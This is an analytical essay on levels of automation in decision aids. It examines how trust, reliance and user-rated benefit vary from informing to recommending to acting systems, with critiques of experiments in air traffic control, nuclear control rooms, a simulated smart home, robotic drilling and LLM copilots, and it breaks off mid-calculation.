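# Trust, Reliance and Rated Benefit at Different Levels of Automation

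## Levels of automation, trust, reliance and rated benefit

An automated decision aid supports a person's decision by selecting information, analysing it, recommending an action or carrying one out. Air traffic controllers, pilots, nuclear plant operators and physicians work with such aids. Human factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, have long classified these aids by level of automation, meaning how much of a task the system does and how much authority it has. The levels range from a person doing everything to the system acting alone. Many aids fall in between, such as those that recommend an action and leave a person to decide whether to carry it out.

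In some settings, users have rated an aid that recommends actions as less beneficial than one that acts on its own. Nobody has shown that this holds in general. Designers usually defend the recommending aid as a way to keep a person in the loop, with the computer providing a calculation and the person making the decision. Whether the users' ratings are surprising depends on exactly what they rated and which aids they compared, and the literature is imprecise about both.

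### Ten levels and four stages

The scale of automation that researchers cite most often comes from undersea robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles that search for, recover and handle objects. An operator can steer every movement of a vehicle or leave some of the work to a computer, and Sheridan and Verplank distinguished ten levels, each dividing the work differently. The levels are listed below in the simplified form that later writers adopted.

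| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decides and acts unaided |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses one and carries it out |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses one and carries it out |
| 4 | Suggests a single option | Accepts or rejects it, then acts |
| 5 | Suggests an option and carries it out on approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its choice after a fixed delay | Can veto during the delay |
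| 7 | Carries out its choice, then reports it | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Carries out its choice and reports only on request | Can ask |
| 9 | Carries out its choice and itself determines whether to report | Learns of it only if a report comes |
| 10 | Chooses and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

Each step up the scale counts as one level, but the steps change very different things. From level 2 to level 4, the list of options gets shorter. Levels 5 and 6 concern who starts the action, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards.

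One remedy is to split the task into parts before grading its automation. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) applied a ten-level scale only to the selection of decisions and actions, and treated handling information and carrying out actions as separate dimensions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divided the handling of information in two, which gives four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These stages correspond to steps in human information processing, which *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) lists as sensory processing, perception, decision-making and response selection. An aid can have a different level of automation at each stage. For example, it might gather all the information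 itself and leave all the analysis to the user.

Suppose two aircraft are converging at the same altitude in a controller's sector. The simplest aid highlights the pair on her radar display and shows how close they will pass, so it acquires information and does some of the analysis. A more automated aid also recommends turning the northern aircraft fifteen degrees right. If she agrees, she radios the pilot herself. In another version, she presses a key and the system transmits the instruction. In the last version, the system transmits it after twenty seconds unless she cancels.

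Each version does more than the one before, so it has what researchers call a higher degree of automation. An aid has a higher degree if it covers later stages of the task, has more authority within a stage, or both. We can score each stage 0 if the person does it, 1 if the person and system share it, and 2 if the system does it and the person can at most veto it. Across the four stages, the highlighting aid scores (2, 1, 0, 0), the recommending aid (2, 1, 1, 0), the aid that transmits on approval (2, 1, 1, 2), and the aid that transmits unless vetoed (2, 1, 2, 2). No stage's score falls from one aid to the next, so the order is clear. The scores only show rank, so a 2 does not mean twice as much automation as a 1.

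Some aids cannot be ranked this way, however. A display might work out every conflict in full, with probabilities and the consequences of each possible turn, but recommend nothing. It would score (2, 2, 0, 0). The recommending aid scores (2, 1, 1, 0), so the display is ahead on analysis and behind on choice, and there is no fact of the matter about which is more automated. If users prefer the rich display to the bare recommendation, they may simply prefer better analysis. In that case, we could not infer anything from the result about the effect of increasing automation.

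### Three arrangements that share a name

Writers call at least three arrangements in the middle of the scale intermediate. At the recommendation level (level 4 in the table), the system proposes and the person decides and acts. Under management by consent (level 5), the system acts only after the person approves. Under management by exception (level 6), the system acts unless the person stops it.

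The differences are easiest to see when the user does nothing. Suppose that, just as the aid produces its fifteen-degree turn, a pilot on the far side of the sector reports an engine failure and the controller looks away for half a minute. With the recommending aid, the two aircraft keep converging. They also keep converging under consent, because the system can't send the turn without her approval, though she could give it with one keystroke. Under exception, the system sends the turn before she has read it, because she hasn't vetoed it. If the turn was sound, the system has resolved a conflict that she had no time for. If the turn points the aircraft at a third one that the system had failed to track, the system has created a conflict she doesn't know about.

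The controller's work also differs between these levels. With the recommending aid, she has to judge the proposal and then carry out her decision. Under consent, she no longer has to carry it out. Under exception, she does not have to approve the proposal either, but if she wants to judge it, she must do so within a time limit. A finding about one level therefore does not automatically apply to adjacent levels, and the description "an intermediate level" is not very informative unless the experimenter also states what the system did when the participant did not respond.

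Researchers also disagree about which aids count as intermediate. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke sketch four tiers for AI-based aids and put most recommending systems in the second highest. They reason that a recommending system has already done the analysis and made the selection before the person starts, which leaves the person to supervise. Their moderate tier holds aids that present evidence for and against several hypotheses but recommend nothing. They offer the tiers as examples along a spectrum, not as distinct levels. Even so, the same aid can be "intermediate" in one study and "high" in another.

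A similar shift can happen at higher levels of automation. At the implementation level, the system chooses and carries out the action while a person supervises. Management by exception is the least automated form of this level, so some experiments that contrast an intermediate level with a high one might compare recommending with management by exception, while others might compare management by exception with near-full autonomy.

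### Trust, reliance and compliance

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They settled on this definition after reviewing others that treated trust as an expectation, a willingness to put oneself at risk, or the state of being at risk. They use Ajzen and Fishbein's framework from social psychology, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. In this framework, trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of letting the system's output or action replace one's own work or judgement.

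People who trust automation do not always rely on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated controller and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, and cases where engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. An air traffic controller may think highly of an aid that recommends solutions but ignore it because she can resolve a simple conflict faster than she can read the proposal. When she has fourteen other aircraft to deal with, she may accept every proposal from an aid she thinks mediocre. In both cases, inferring her trust from her behaviour would give the wrong result.

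Akash and colleagues define compliance as agreeing with a system's recommendation when it issues one. They reserve "reliance" for systems that act, where the user either leaves the action alone or takes over. Reliance in the wide sense covers both.

Their experiment incidentally shows how much compliance can differ from trust. Participants had to search a series of buildings as fast as possible, and before each search a robot reported whether gunmen were inside and recommended light or heavy armour. A search in heavy armour took about 7 seconds and was safe. Light armour cut that to 3 seconds, but a participant who met gunmen lost a further 20. If *p* is the chance of gunmen, a search in light armour takes 3 + 20*p* seconds on average, which is less than 7 only when *p* is below 0.2. A participant who cares only about speed might believe that the robot is wrong one time in four, whichever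 report it gives. After an all-clear, he would put the chance of gunmen at 0.25, so he would reject the advice and wear heavy armour. After a warning, he would put it at 0.75 and comply. He has the same confidence in both reports but follows only the warning, because wrongly choosing light armour loses more time than wrongly choosing heavy armour.

Akash and colleagues make the opposite assumption in their mathematical model of the user, where compliance depends only on trust. They do this because they want to estimate trust continuously while people work, and people can't fill in a questionnaire every few seconds. But any effect of the stakes on compliance then has to appear in the model as a change in trust.

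The wider literature on measurement has the same problem. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, describe trust as a latent variable, which researchers must infer because they cannot observe it. Questionnaires, counts of behaviour and physiological recordings each capture some part of the process that involves trust, but often something closely related to trust rather than trust itself. In the model that Kohn and colleagues use to organise the field, trust is only one of six components. The others include how trustworthy the system seems, the person's general readiness to trust, and the risk-taking that follows. They also complain that novice researchers tend to write their own questionnaires without validating them. It is therefore useful to check whether a result about trust comes from attitudes that participants reported or from the experimenter's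 count of how often they went along with the system.

### Misuse and disuse

Whether reliance is good or bad depends on how capable the system is. Lee and See use two terms from Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation where its capabilities do not warrant it, and disuse is rejecting capabilities that it does have. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit. Complacency (checking a system less than its error rate and the stakes call for) and automation bias (using a system's output instead of weighing the evidence oneself) are both forms of misuse.

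The parallel terms for the attitude are overtrust, when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust, when it falls short. Lee and See use "calibration" for a match between trust and capability. They add that a person can trust an aid as a whole, or trust one of its functions and not another. The controller in the example might think the system excellent at spotting conflicts and poor at resolving them. If she rates her trust in "the system" only once, at the end of a shift, the rating will hide this difference, which a designer would want to know about.

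### Rated benefit

Rated benefit is the user's own judgement, after using an aid, of how much it helped. Users can misjudge this, so their ratings may not match the time saved or errors avoided. Rated benefit also differs from trust, which is an expectation about what the system will do when something is at stake. A user may fully trust a pocket calculator but get no benefit from it for sums they can do faster in their head. Benefit is always relative to an alternative, such as no aid, last year's aid, or the other aids in the same experiment, and questionnaires do not always specify which.

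Suppose the controller uses each of three aids for a week, faces twenty conflicts each week, and answers the same questions every Friday. The figures are invented.

| Aid | Trust (1 to 7) | Reliance (conflicts out of 20) | Rated benefit (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights the aircraft | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Recommends a turn | 5 | 13 | 3 |
| Makes the turn unless vetoed | 4 | 18 | 6 |

The controller's trust falls as the aid does more. She can quickly check a highlighted pair against the radar picture, but an aid that sends instructions to aircraft can do harm before she notices, so she expects more of it before she feels comfortable. Her reliance still rises, because vetoing takes attention, most of the turns are acceptable, and on several of the eighteen occasions she was busy elsewhere and the delay ran out before she could veto. Rated benefit follows neither pattern. She likes the aid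 that acts because it clears conflicts off her screen, and she likes the highlighting because it finds them. The recommendation makes her re-examine the conflict to judge the proposed turn, and she still has to make the decision herself.

She holds one consistent set of opinions, yet a researcher who measured only trust would report that she prefers the least automated aid, while one who logged her behaviour would report the reverse. The reliance column is also hard to compare across rows, because it counts a different behaviour in each. Relying on the highlighting aid means not searching the rest of the display. With the recommending aid, it means accepting the recommendation, and with the aid that acts, it means not vetoing the action, which a person can do while thinking about something else.

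### The weak claim and the strong claim

"Users rate the middle low" can mean two things. Let *B*(info) be the rated benefit of an aid that only supplies or analyses information, *B*(rec) that of an aid that recommends, and *B*(impl) that of an aid that chooses and acts under supervision.

- The weak claim: *B*(rec) < *B*(impl). Users rate the recommendation level as less beneficial than the implementation level.
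- The strong claim: *B*(rec) < *B*(impl) and *B*(rec) < *B*(info). Users rate the recommendation level below both the level above it and the level below it.

The strong claim entails the weak one, but not the reverse. Ratings of 3, 4 and 6 for the three aids satisfy the weak claim and show only that users find an aid more helpful the more it does. Only the strong claim describes a dip in the middle, so an experiment without a purely informational aid cannot support it, whatever participants thought of the recommendations. Neither claim implies that users would be happier with no aid, which would require a separate comparison.

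Averages can also hide how individual users rank the aids. Suppose half the users rate the three aids 7, 4 and 3 because they like to keep control, and the other half rate them 3, 4 and 7 because they like to hand it over. The group means are 5, 4 and 5, which satisfies the strong claim, yet every user ranks the recommending aid second. Experiments in which each participant tries only one aid cannot detect this, because no participant compares the three.

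The weak claim conflicts with the case for intermediate levels of automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) describes the argument that an intermediate level keeps the operator involved. The operator should then have better situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The operator should also suffer less from the out-of-the-loop problem, the difficulty that people who have been supervising have in detecting a failure and taking over. On this view, an intermediate level is a safe compromise that keeps much of the computer's help and much of the person's vigilance. If the weak claim is true, users value this compromise less than the alternative, even though designers chose it for their sake.

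That is awkward but not contradictory, because safety and rated benefit are different quantities, and an arrangement might do well on one and badly on the other. A user who rates an aid after a week without failures has had no chance to learn how useful his vigilance was.

The strong claim is odder, for a different reason. If the aid that highlights the aircraft also gave a recommendation, and nothing else changed, the controller would have everything she had before plus a suggestion she could ignore. If ignoring it had no drawback, the addition could not leave her worse off, and she would have no reason to rate the aid lower. So anyone who makes the strong claim about aids that differ only in this way must hold that ignoring a recommendation does have a drawback, or that users misjudge what the recommendation does for them. Both are possible, but each needs its own evidence.

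### Whether levels form a scale at all

All of this assumes that levels of automation form an order, with the recommendation level in the middle. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt this in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, a reply to David Kaber, a human factors researcher who defends the framework. They object to using levels to describe real systems or to predict what people will do with those systems.

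Jamieson and Skraaning's best evidence against the description comes from aviation. Several airlines had written cockpit policies around explicit levels of automation. After some experience, a number of them concluded that this assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist", in the words of a 2013 report on flight path management. Pilots select the autopilot, flight director, autothrottle and flight management system independently and in different combinations, so a cockpit with the autothrottle on and the autopilot off is neither above nor below one with the settings reversed. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots combine the features as the situation required. Jamieson and Skraaning also recall a 2014 petroleum engineering workshop where a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful for designing drilling automation, and nobody did. This is a single anecdote, but the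 people in the room were building the systems.

On prediction, Jamieson and Skraaning examine a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that had reported regular effects of the degree of automation on performance, workload and situation awareness. Only four of the experiments had participants who were not students. Kendall's tau runs from −1, when a measure falls steadily as automation rises, to 1, when it rises steadily. For routine performance, tau was −0.816, 0, 0 and 1 in those four experiments. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own study, which used licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator, tau was 0 for both routine performance and workload. It was 1 for situation awareness, so the operators understood their plant better with more automation, whereas the meta-analysis had found the opposite tendency.

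The zeros are limited evidence because there were only five experiments, and a zero in this method means that the experiment found no statistically significant difference between levels, which does not show that there was none. Jamieson and Skraaning also grant that the framework may predict well enough for simple tasks. Still, anyone who applies a result from students in a laboratory to professionals in a control room needs to show that it holds there.

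According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber defends levels of automation on the grounds that they are convenient, that human factors research offers designers nothing better, and that finer-grained levels would predict more accurately. He points to the car industry, where the standards body SAE has adopted six levels of driving automation. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the SAE scheme leaves out automated emergency braking and lane keeping assistance, although both intervene in the driving task that the scheme grades. They also see no reason to keep a theory that fails just because no replacement is ready, which seems right as far as prediction goes.

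Levels of automation still describe who does what, and the objections leave this more modest defence mostly intact. Even Jamieson and Skraaning allow that levels offer "an intuitive description". To interpret a rating, a reader has to know whether the aid suggested a turn, waited for approval or went ahead, and the vocabulary of levels and stages conveys that compactly, even if it predicts nothing. The weak and strong claims require only that the aids being compared have a definite order for one function, such as resolving a conflict between two aircraft, and not that a single scale fits all automation. The degree of automation provides that order whenever the aids differ at only one stage, or at several stages in the same direction.

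The aviation example limits how far this result generalizes. When users can switch on an aid's functions separately, there may be no real intermediate level of automation. A low rating for recommendations therefore applies to a particular function and a particular set of alternatives, and it cannot be transferred from a radar screen to a cockpit or a car just because the levels have the same number.

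## What users report as automation rises

In studies that compared two or more levels of automation, users' ratings did not follow a single pattern. Air traffic controllers trusted a tool more when it did more, while students in a simulated nuclear control room trusted two levels of automation about equally. In a simulated home, trust was lowest when the system only made suggestions, which resembles the dip in the strong claim. People who drilled holes with a robot's help had the best experience at moderate levels of support, and people who used office software assistants preferred one that guided them over one that did the task for them.

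Experimenters defined "more automation" differently, and few asked users about its benefit. A result is relevant to the weak claim only if the experiment compared a level of automation that made recommendations with one that acted. For the strong claim, the experiment also needed a third level that only provided information. Most of the experiments did not meet these conditions.

### Trust ratings from control rooms

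*Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment* (Willems and Heiney, 2002) reports a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration in which 16 professional controllers ran simulated traffic with three sets of equipment. They worked in pairs, one at the radar display and one assisting, and took turns in each seat. With "no automation", they had paper strips showing each aircraft's flight plan. "Limited automation" replaced the strips with an electronic list that marked an aircraft in red or yellow when the computer predicted a conflict. "Full automation" added a map of the predicted conflicts and trial planning, which lets a controller enter a possible change of altitude, speed or route and see whether it would remove the conflict.

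Willems and Heiney asked about trust only at the two levels that included the tool. On ten-point scales, the controllers rated how predictable the tool was, how well it predicted the outcome of plans for keeping aircraft apart, how well it could predict conflicts, and how much technical knowledge it contained. Taken together, the four ratings differed significantly between the two levels, and Willems and Heiney conclude that trust fell when automation was reduced.

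The evidence is weaker for each question taken alone. Four separate tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁴), so Willems and Heiney lowered the threshold to 1.3%. No difference between the levels was significant at that threshold. The clearest difference, significant only at 5%, was in ratings of how well the tool predicted the outcome of the controllers' plans. But the limited version had no trial planning, so controllers could not try out a plan on it, and a lower score on that question may simply reflect the missing function.

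The computer also used the same algorithms at both levels, but the display changed. The limited version's list showed that an aircraft was in conflict without identifying the other aircraft, so a controller could not easily check the warning. Willems and Heiney suggest that this may have reduced trust.

The data were also incomplete, because a mistake in assigning conditions meant that the first ten controllers did not experience all of them. Willems and Heiney filled the gaps with overall averages. This makes the conditions look more alike, which could have hidden a difference, but it also makes the scores look less variable than they are, which could have exaggerated one. The researchers repeated their analyses on the six controllers with complete data, a very small group.

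Even if the trust result is sound, it supports neither claim. In this experiment, the controller thought of the change and the tool checked it, even under "full automation". The tool never recommended a change or carried one out, so both rated versions were informational aids below the recommendation level, one with a richer display than the other.

The controllers trusted the full tool more than the limited one, but they also rated the fully automated scenarios as more difficult than those with paper strips, which suggests that trust is not a good measure of benefit. Willems and Heiney think the difficulty arose because the controllers were new to the tool, after two days of classroom instruction and one of practice, whereas they used paper strips without thinking. Trust was also lowest in heavy traffic, when the controllers most needed help. The tool's algorithms had not changed, but the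 controllers had less time to explore what it could do.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has sponsored a comparison of automation levels higher up the scale. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, describes two experiments in a simulated control room, only one of which compared management by consent with management by exception, the higher level. The abstract reports no overall difference in trust between the two levels and no consistent fall in workload at the higher one.

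That experiment had 45 participants recruited from a university, and none had experience operating a plant. Each worked as a reactor operator in a crew with two researchers who followed a script. The crew worked through a 25-step emergency procedure for a loss of electrical power, and a computerised system helped with each step. At the consent level, the participant had to approve or override the system's result. At the exception level, the system went ahead unless the participant overrode it within a set time. Every participant used both levels, and the order was balanced across participants. The system gave a wrong result on two of the steps, and the researchers had told participants that it was highly reliable but not perfect.

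After each run, participants filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire scored from 12 to 84. Average scores were in the mid-50s at both levels of automation, and slightly but not significantly higher under exception. A person's general readiness to trust technology, which the researchers measured beforehand, predicted the scores better than the level of automation did. It correlated with trust at 0.37 under consent and 0.43 under exception.

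The two levels differed more in how demanding they felt. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated time pressure at 28 under exception and 19 under consent. Their overall workload scores were 25 and 22, which was not a significant difference. While they worked, they also gave ratings from 1 to 5 for each type of step:

| Type of step | Workload under consent | Workload under exception |
|---|---|---|
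| Checking the state of an instrument | 1.41 | 1.76 |
| Operating a control | 1.24 | 1.62 |
| Watching an instrument for a change | 1.59 | 1.51 |

Participants found the system that needed less from them slightly more demanding on two of the three types of step. But they responded faster under exception, in 7.3 seconds on average compared with 8.8. Watkins and colleagues suggest that people under exception had to keep track of how long they had left to override the system, which took effort. All of these workload scores are low, so it is unclear whether the difference would matter in a real control room.

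The other experiment, with 31 participants, used management by consent throughout, so it cannot show how ratings change with the level of automation. The abstract, however, describes the two levels as if both experiments had used them. The researchers varied workload in this experiment by highlighting either the exact control the participant needed or a larger area containing it.

Neither experiment had a manual condition, so the finding that workload did not consistently fall comes only from comparing exception with consent. It does not show whether automation reduced workload compared with running the plant by hand. Watkins and colleagues remark that workload seemed lower than in earlier experiments without automation at the same facility, but this is weak evidence because the experiments involved different groups of people.

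The experiment also had no recommendation level, because the system carried out the steps at both levels. It therefore tests neither claim, but it is evidence against the simple assumption that people trust a system more, or find their work easier, with each small increase in automation.

### A low score for suggestions in a simulated home

The result closest to the strong claim comes from Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*. They built a three-dimensional simulation of a living room that people could visit in a web browser. Participants walked around the room and used a virtual phone to switch on the lights, television, fan and air conditioner or to move the blinds. The home's own part in this had four levels:

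- **Level 0:** It only carried out the user's commands.
- **Level 1:** It gave information or suggestions, such as a notice that energy use was high and what it cost.
- **Level 2:** It chose an action and carried it out if the user clicked "Yes".
- **Level 3:** It carried out whatever actions it chose. The user could not prevent them and got no explicit report of them.

The experiment also varied how often the home spoke or acted, and how strongly this conflicted with what the user wanted. In a strong conflict, for example, the user turned the lights on and the home turned them off to save energy. With four levels of automation, two frequencies and two intensities of conflict, there were 16 versions. Each participant used only one version, then completed a 12-item trust questionnaire and separate questions about acceptance.

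The abstract mentions 324 participants, but Halvachi and colleagues analyzed far fewer. They removed careless and suspicious responses, and their participant table adds up to 128, with eight people per version and 32 per level. These participants had an average age of 26, about 84% were men, and many rated themselves as experienced with computers.

| What the home did | Trust (mean) | Trust (standard deviation) | Acceptance (mean) |
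|---|---|---|---|
| Only obeyed commands | 6.71 | 1.81 | 3.93 |
| Informed or suggested | 5.12 | 2.31 | 3.75 |
| Acted on approval | 6.35 | 1.00 | 4.43 |
| Acted by itself | 5.83 | 1.49 | 3.89 |

Trust was lowest at the suggesting level. Halvachi and colleagues tested homes with little conflict and homes with a lot separately, and in both groups people trusted the suggesting home significantly less than each of the other three. Trust ratings also varied most among users of the suggesting level, as measured by standard deviation.

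Halvachi and colleagues expected conflicts to reduce trust more at higher levels of automation, because a user can reject a bad suggestion but can't undo an action that has already caused harm. They consider the hypothesis confirmed, since the effect of conflict did depend on the level of automation. But the same reasoning implies that suggestions should be a safe choice for preserving trust, and they had not predicted that the home that made suggestions would have the lowest trust, even when there was a lot of conflict.

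The results for trust therefore show a dip, but they fall short of the strong claim, partly because of how the levels were defined. The suggesting home combined informing with recommending, which are separate in the claim. A notice about energy costs, for example, informs users but leaves them to work out what to do. The level below it was a home with no automation at all. People can easily trust a home that only does what they tell it to, because there is hardly anything to trust it with. It is also unclear what would count as a conflict in a home that never acted on its own initiative.

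The other difficulty is that trust and rated benefit are different things. The acceptance questions come closer to measuring benefit, because participants rated whether the home would be useful, whether it would make routine tasks easier and whether they would buy it. The score also included questions about control and reliability, so it measured more than benefit. The suggesting home again had the lowest average, at 3.75, but the manual home's was only 0.18 higher and the acting home's 0.14 higher. With 32 people per level and the residual variance that Halvachi and colleagues report, the standard error of each difference is about 0.25. Both differences are smaller than that, so they could easily be due to chance.

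The home that acted on approval scored 0.68 higher on acceptance than the suggesting home, or about 2.7 standard errors. Acceptance therefore peaked at management by consent and was roughly equal at the other levels. A researcher who had measured only acceptance would more likely have reported that people like to approve what their home does than the problem with suggestions that appears in the trust ratings.

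### Partial help that people preferred

Two experiments from 2025 are evidence against a dip. In *Beyond Task Performance* (Kille, Robens and colleagues, 2025), people made coat racks using a cordless drill attached to a robot arm. They had to drill eight evenly spaced holes in a board at a downward angle of 15 degrees. As the drill came close to the board, the arm pulled it towards the correct position and angle, as if by springs, but the arm never moved to a hole on its own. The experimenters raised the level of automation by making the springs stiffer. The vertical stiffness was 80 newtons per metre with light support, 400 with medium and 520 with strong. A fourth mode had no springs.

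All participants used all four modes in varied order, drilling four boards in each. After each mode they rated their experience on several questionnaires. "Flow" means being absorbed in an activity that runs smoothly, and "sense of agency" means feeling that one controls what happens. They also rated their satisfaction with the result of their work. These are the averages for the 26 people whose data the researchers could use, on seven-point scales:

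| Robot's support | Flow | Sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Light | 5.23 | 5.21 |
| Medium | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Strong | 4.40 | 3.26 |

Kille and colleagues describe this as an inverted U, with the best experience in the middle. The evidence is weaker for the side of the U that includes the mode without springs. In the three modes with springs, the robot carried the full weight of the drill and its sensors, about 2.5 kilograms. In the mode without springs, it carried only half a kilogram, so the user had to hold up most of the rest. People may have disliked that mode because the drill was heavy, in which case their ratings are weak evidence about guidance.

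The drill floated in both the light and strong support modes, so the decline between them does not have this problem. Flow and the sense of agency were both significantly lower with strong support than with light. People drilled more accurately as support increased, so poorer robot performance does not explain their worse experience.

Satisfaction with the result averaged 3.77 without support and 4.85 with either medium or strong support. Strong guidance reduced people's sense of control, but they were as satisfied with the holes as they were under medium guidance. Satisfaction is the closest of these measures to rated benefit, and it rose and then levelled off instead of peaking at medium support.

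The drilling experiment tests neither claim directly, because none of its modes recommended anything. It does show that a middle level of automation can feel better than either extreme. It also shows that how ratings change as automation rises depends on the question asked, even when the same people rate the same machine within an hour.

Khurana, Su and colleagues (2025) came closer to comparing advice with action in *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*. They built two "copilots", assistants based on large language models that work inside another program. Twenty people used both for data analysis in Google Sheets and for visual design in Figma, an interface design tool. One copilot tried to carry out the whole task the user described. The other gave step-by-step instructions with pictures of the relevant buttons, and automated only trivial or repetitive steps. Before it automated a step, the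 user could correct the details it had taken from the request.

People rated the guiding copilot higher than the acting copilot for control, for the usefulness of the software and for how well it helped them learn the program. They also completed more tasks with it, and more accurately. Some participants, particularly men with a background in computer science, valued the acting copilot because it saved time on simpler visual tasks. Some people found the guiding copilot's instructions too detailed for things they already knew how to do, and others could not match its pictures to the buttons on the screen.

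Usefulness is close to rated benefit, and an assistant that tells the user which button to press next is recommending an action. If we read the ratings this way, people rated the aid that recommended actions above the one that performed them, which is the opposite of the weak claim. However, the guiding copilot also performed some steps when the user asked it to, so it was not purely a recommender.

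A more serious problem is that the acting copilot often could not complete the task. Khurana and colleagues gave it a set of basic functions and instructed it always to attempt full automation. It could fail when a request combined several operations, as the more complex tasks in the experiment did. For example, when asked to sort some data and colour the cells that met a condition, it might colour the entire sheet. Khurana and colleagues wanted it to be as fallible as commercial copilots were at the time, which is reasonable for deciding which product people should use. But participants had to spend time retrying and correcting errors, so their ratings may show a preference for guidance or only for the assistant that completed the task.

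### How far the evidence reaches

The table below lists what each experiment can contribute. "Not tested" means the experiment lacked an automation level or a question needed to test the claim.

| Experiment | Levels that people rated | What they rated | Weak claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willems and Heiney | Two informational aids | Trust | Not tested | Not tested |
| Watkins and colleagues | Consent and exception | Trust, workload | Not tested | Not tested |
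| Halvachi and colleagues | Manual, suggesting, acting on approval, acting alone | Trust, acceptance | Similar pattern for trust, no clear difference for acceptance | Similar pattern for trust, but with a manual home as the lower level |
| Kille and colleagues | Four strengths of physical guidance | Flow, agency, satisfaction | Not tested | Not tested |
| Khurana and colleagues | Guiding and acting | Usefulness, control, learning | Opposite result | Not tested |

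None of these experiments establishes the strong claim. The simulated home experiment covered the widest range of automation levels, but it treated informing and recommending as one level, and its clear result was about trust. The results relevant to the weak claim conflict. People trusted the home more when it acted than when it suggested actions, but they found a copilot less useful when it acted than when it guided them.

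The two results could both be right, because the suggestions served different purposes. Participants in the simulated home already knew how to turn on a lamp and had not asked for a comment on energy costs. A spreadsheet user who doesn't know how to apply conditional colouring has asked for help, and each instruction moves the task forward. If this difference explains the results, users give a recommendation a low rating when they could easily have managed without it. This is a conjecture, since neither experiment varied how much users needed the advice, but giving the same recommendations to novices and experts could test it.

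The type of participant also limits the evidence. Only Willems and Heiney studied professionals doing their own work, and those participants never rated a recommendation. Participants in the simulated control room had no experience of the job, and Kille and colleagues' participants were mostly people in their twenties who did not drill for a living. Experts have more to lose from a poor recommendation and less to learn from a good one, so novices' ratings may not predict theirs.

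### How a test can create a dip

An experiment might also find a low rating in the middle because of the way it compares the aids. Order is one possible cause. People judge an aid partly by comparison with whatever they used just before it. Suppose that on a ten-point scale, an informing aid deserves a 4, a recommending aid a 4.5 and an acting aid a 6, so that benefit rises with each level. Suppose also that a user who has just tried another aid shifts the new rating by half the difference between the two. If everyone uses the informing aid, then the acting aid, then the recommending aid, the ratings are:

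- Informing: 4, because nothing came before it.
- Acting: 6 + ½(6 − 4) = 7.
- Recommending: 4.5 + ½(4.5 − 6) = 3.75.

Users now rate the recommending aid lowest of the three, although it is better than the informing aid. They rate it low because it came straight after the best aid.

The usual remedy is counterbalancing, or using every possible order equally often. With three aids there are six orders. Each aid comes first in two of them and directly follows each of the other aids in two. If *v* is the rating an aid deserves, *m* is the average of the three deserved ratings and *k* is the strength of the contrast (here ½), the aid's average rating over the six orders is *v* + *k*(*v* − *m*). The ratings in the example become about 3.6, 4.3 and 6.6. Contrast still exaggerates the differences, but the aids are now ranked correctly. Kille and colleagues balanced the order of their conditions,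 as did Watkins and colleagues. Willems and Heiney tried to do the same, but the balancing went wrong for more than half of their participants.

An experimenter can avoid contrast between aids by giving each person only one, as Halvachi and colleagues did, but people then compare the aid with what they expected. The web page for the simulated home told visitors that the home would perform some tasks automatically, without their control, and might refuse some of their commands. Visitors who read this and then got a home that obeyed them may have been pleasantly surprised, while those who got notices about electricity may have expected more automation. If so, the introduction would have raised the rating of the manual home and lowered that of the suggesting one, producing part of the dip.

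In most of these experiments the interfaces were unequal, so the less popular version differed from the other in more than its level of automation. The controllers' limited tool did not show which aircraft were in conflict with each other, the drill was heavier in the mode without guidance, and the guiding copilot had pictures that the acting one lacked. A fair comparison would keep the same algorithm, display and explanations, and change only what happens after the system has found an answer.

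Interruptions are harder to equalise because they depend partly on the level of automation. A system that makes suggestions has to get the user's attention, while one that acts on its own can stay silent. In the simulated home, the high-frequency version that made suggestions could show its energy warning every 30 seconds. Halvachi and colleagues report that frequency had no significant effect on trust. For acceptance, however, they found a significant interaction between frequency and level (p = 0.03), so how often the home intervened mattered more at some levels than at others. The repeated warnings may have annoyed people, in which case a designer could improve the ratings by sending fewer of them, without changing the level of automation.

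Flawless automation distorts the comparison in a more predictable way. Suppose an acting aid saves the user 20 seconds on each task, and a recommending aid saves 10, because the user still has to read the advice and carry it out. An error costs 100 seconds if nobody catches it. Users catch four out of five wrong recommendations but none of the acting aid's errors. If *e* is the share of tasks on which the system is wrong, the average saving per task is:

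- Acting aid: 20 − 100*e* seconds.
- Recommending aid: 10 − 20*e* seconds.

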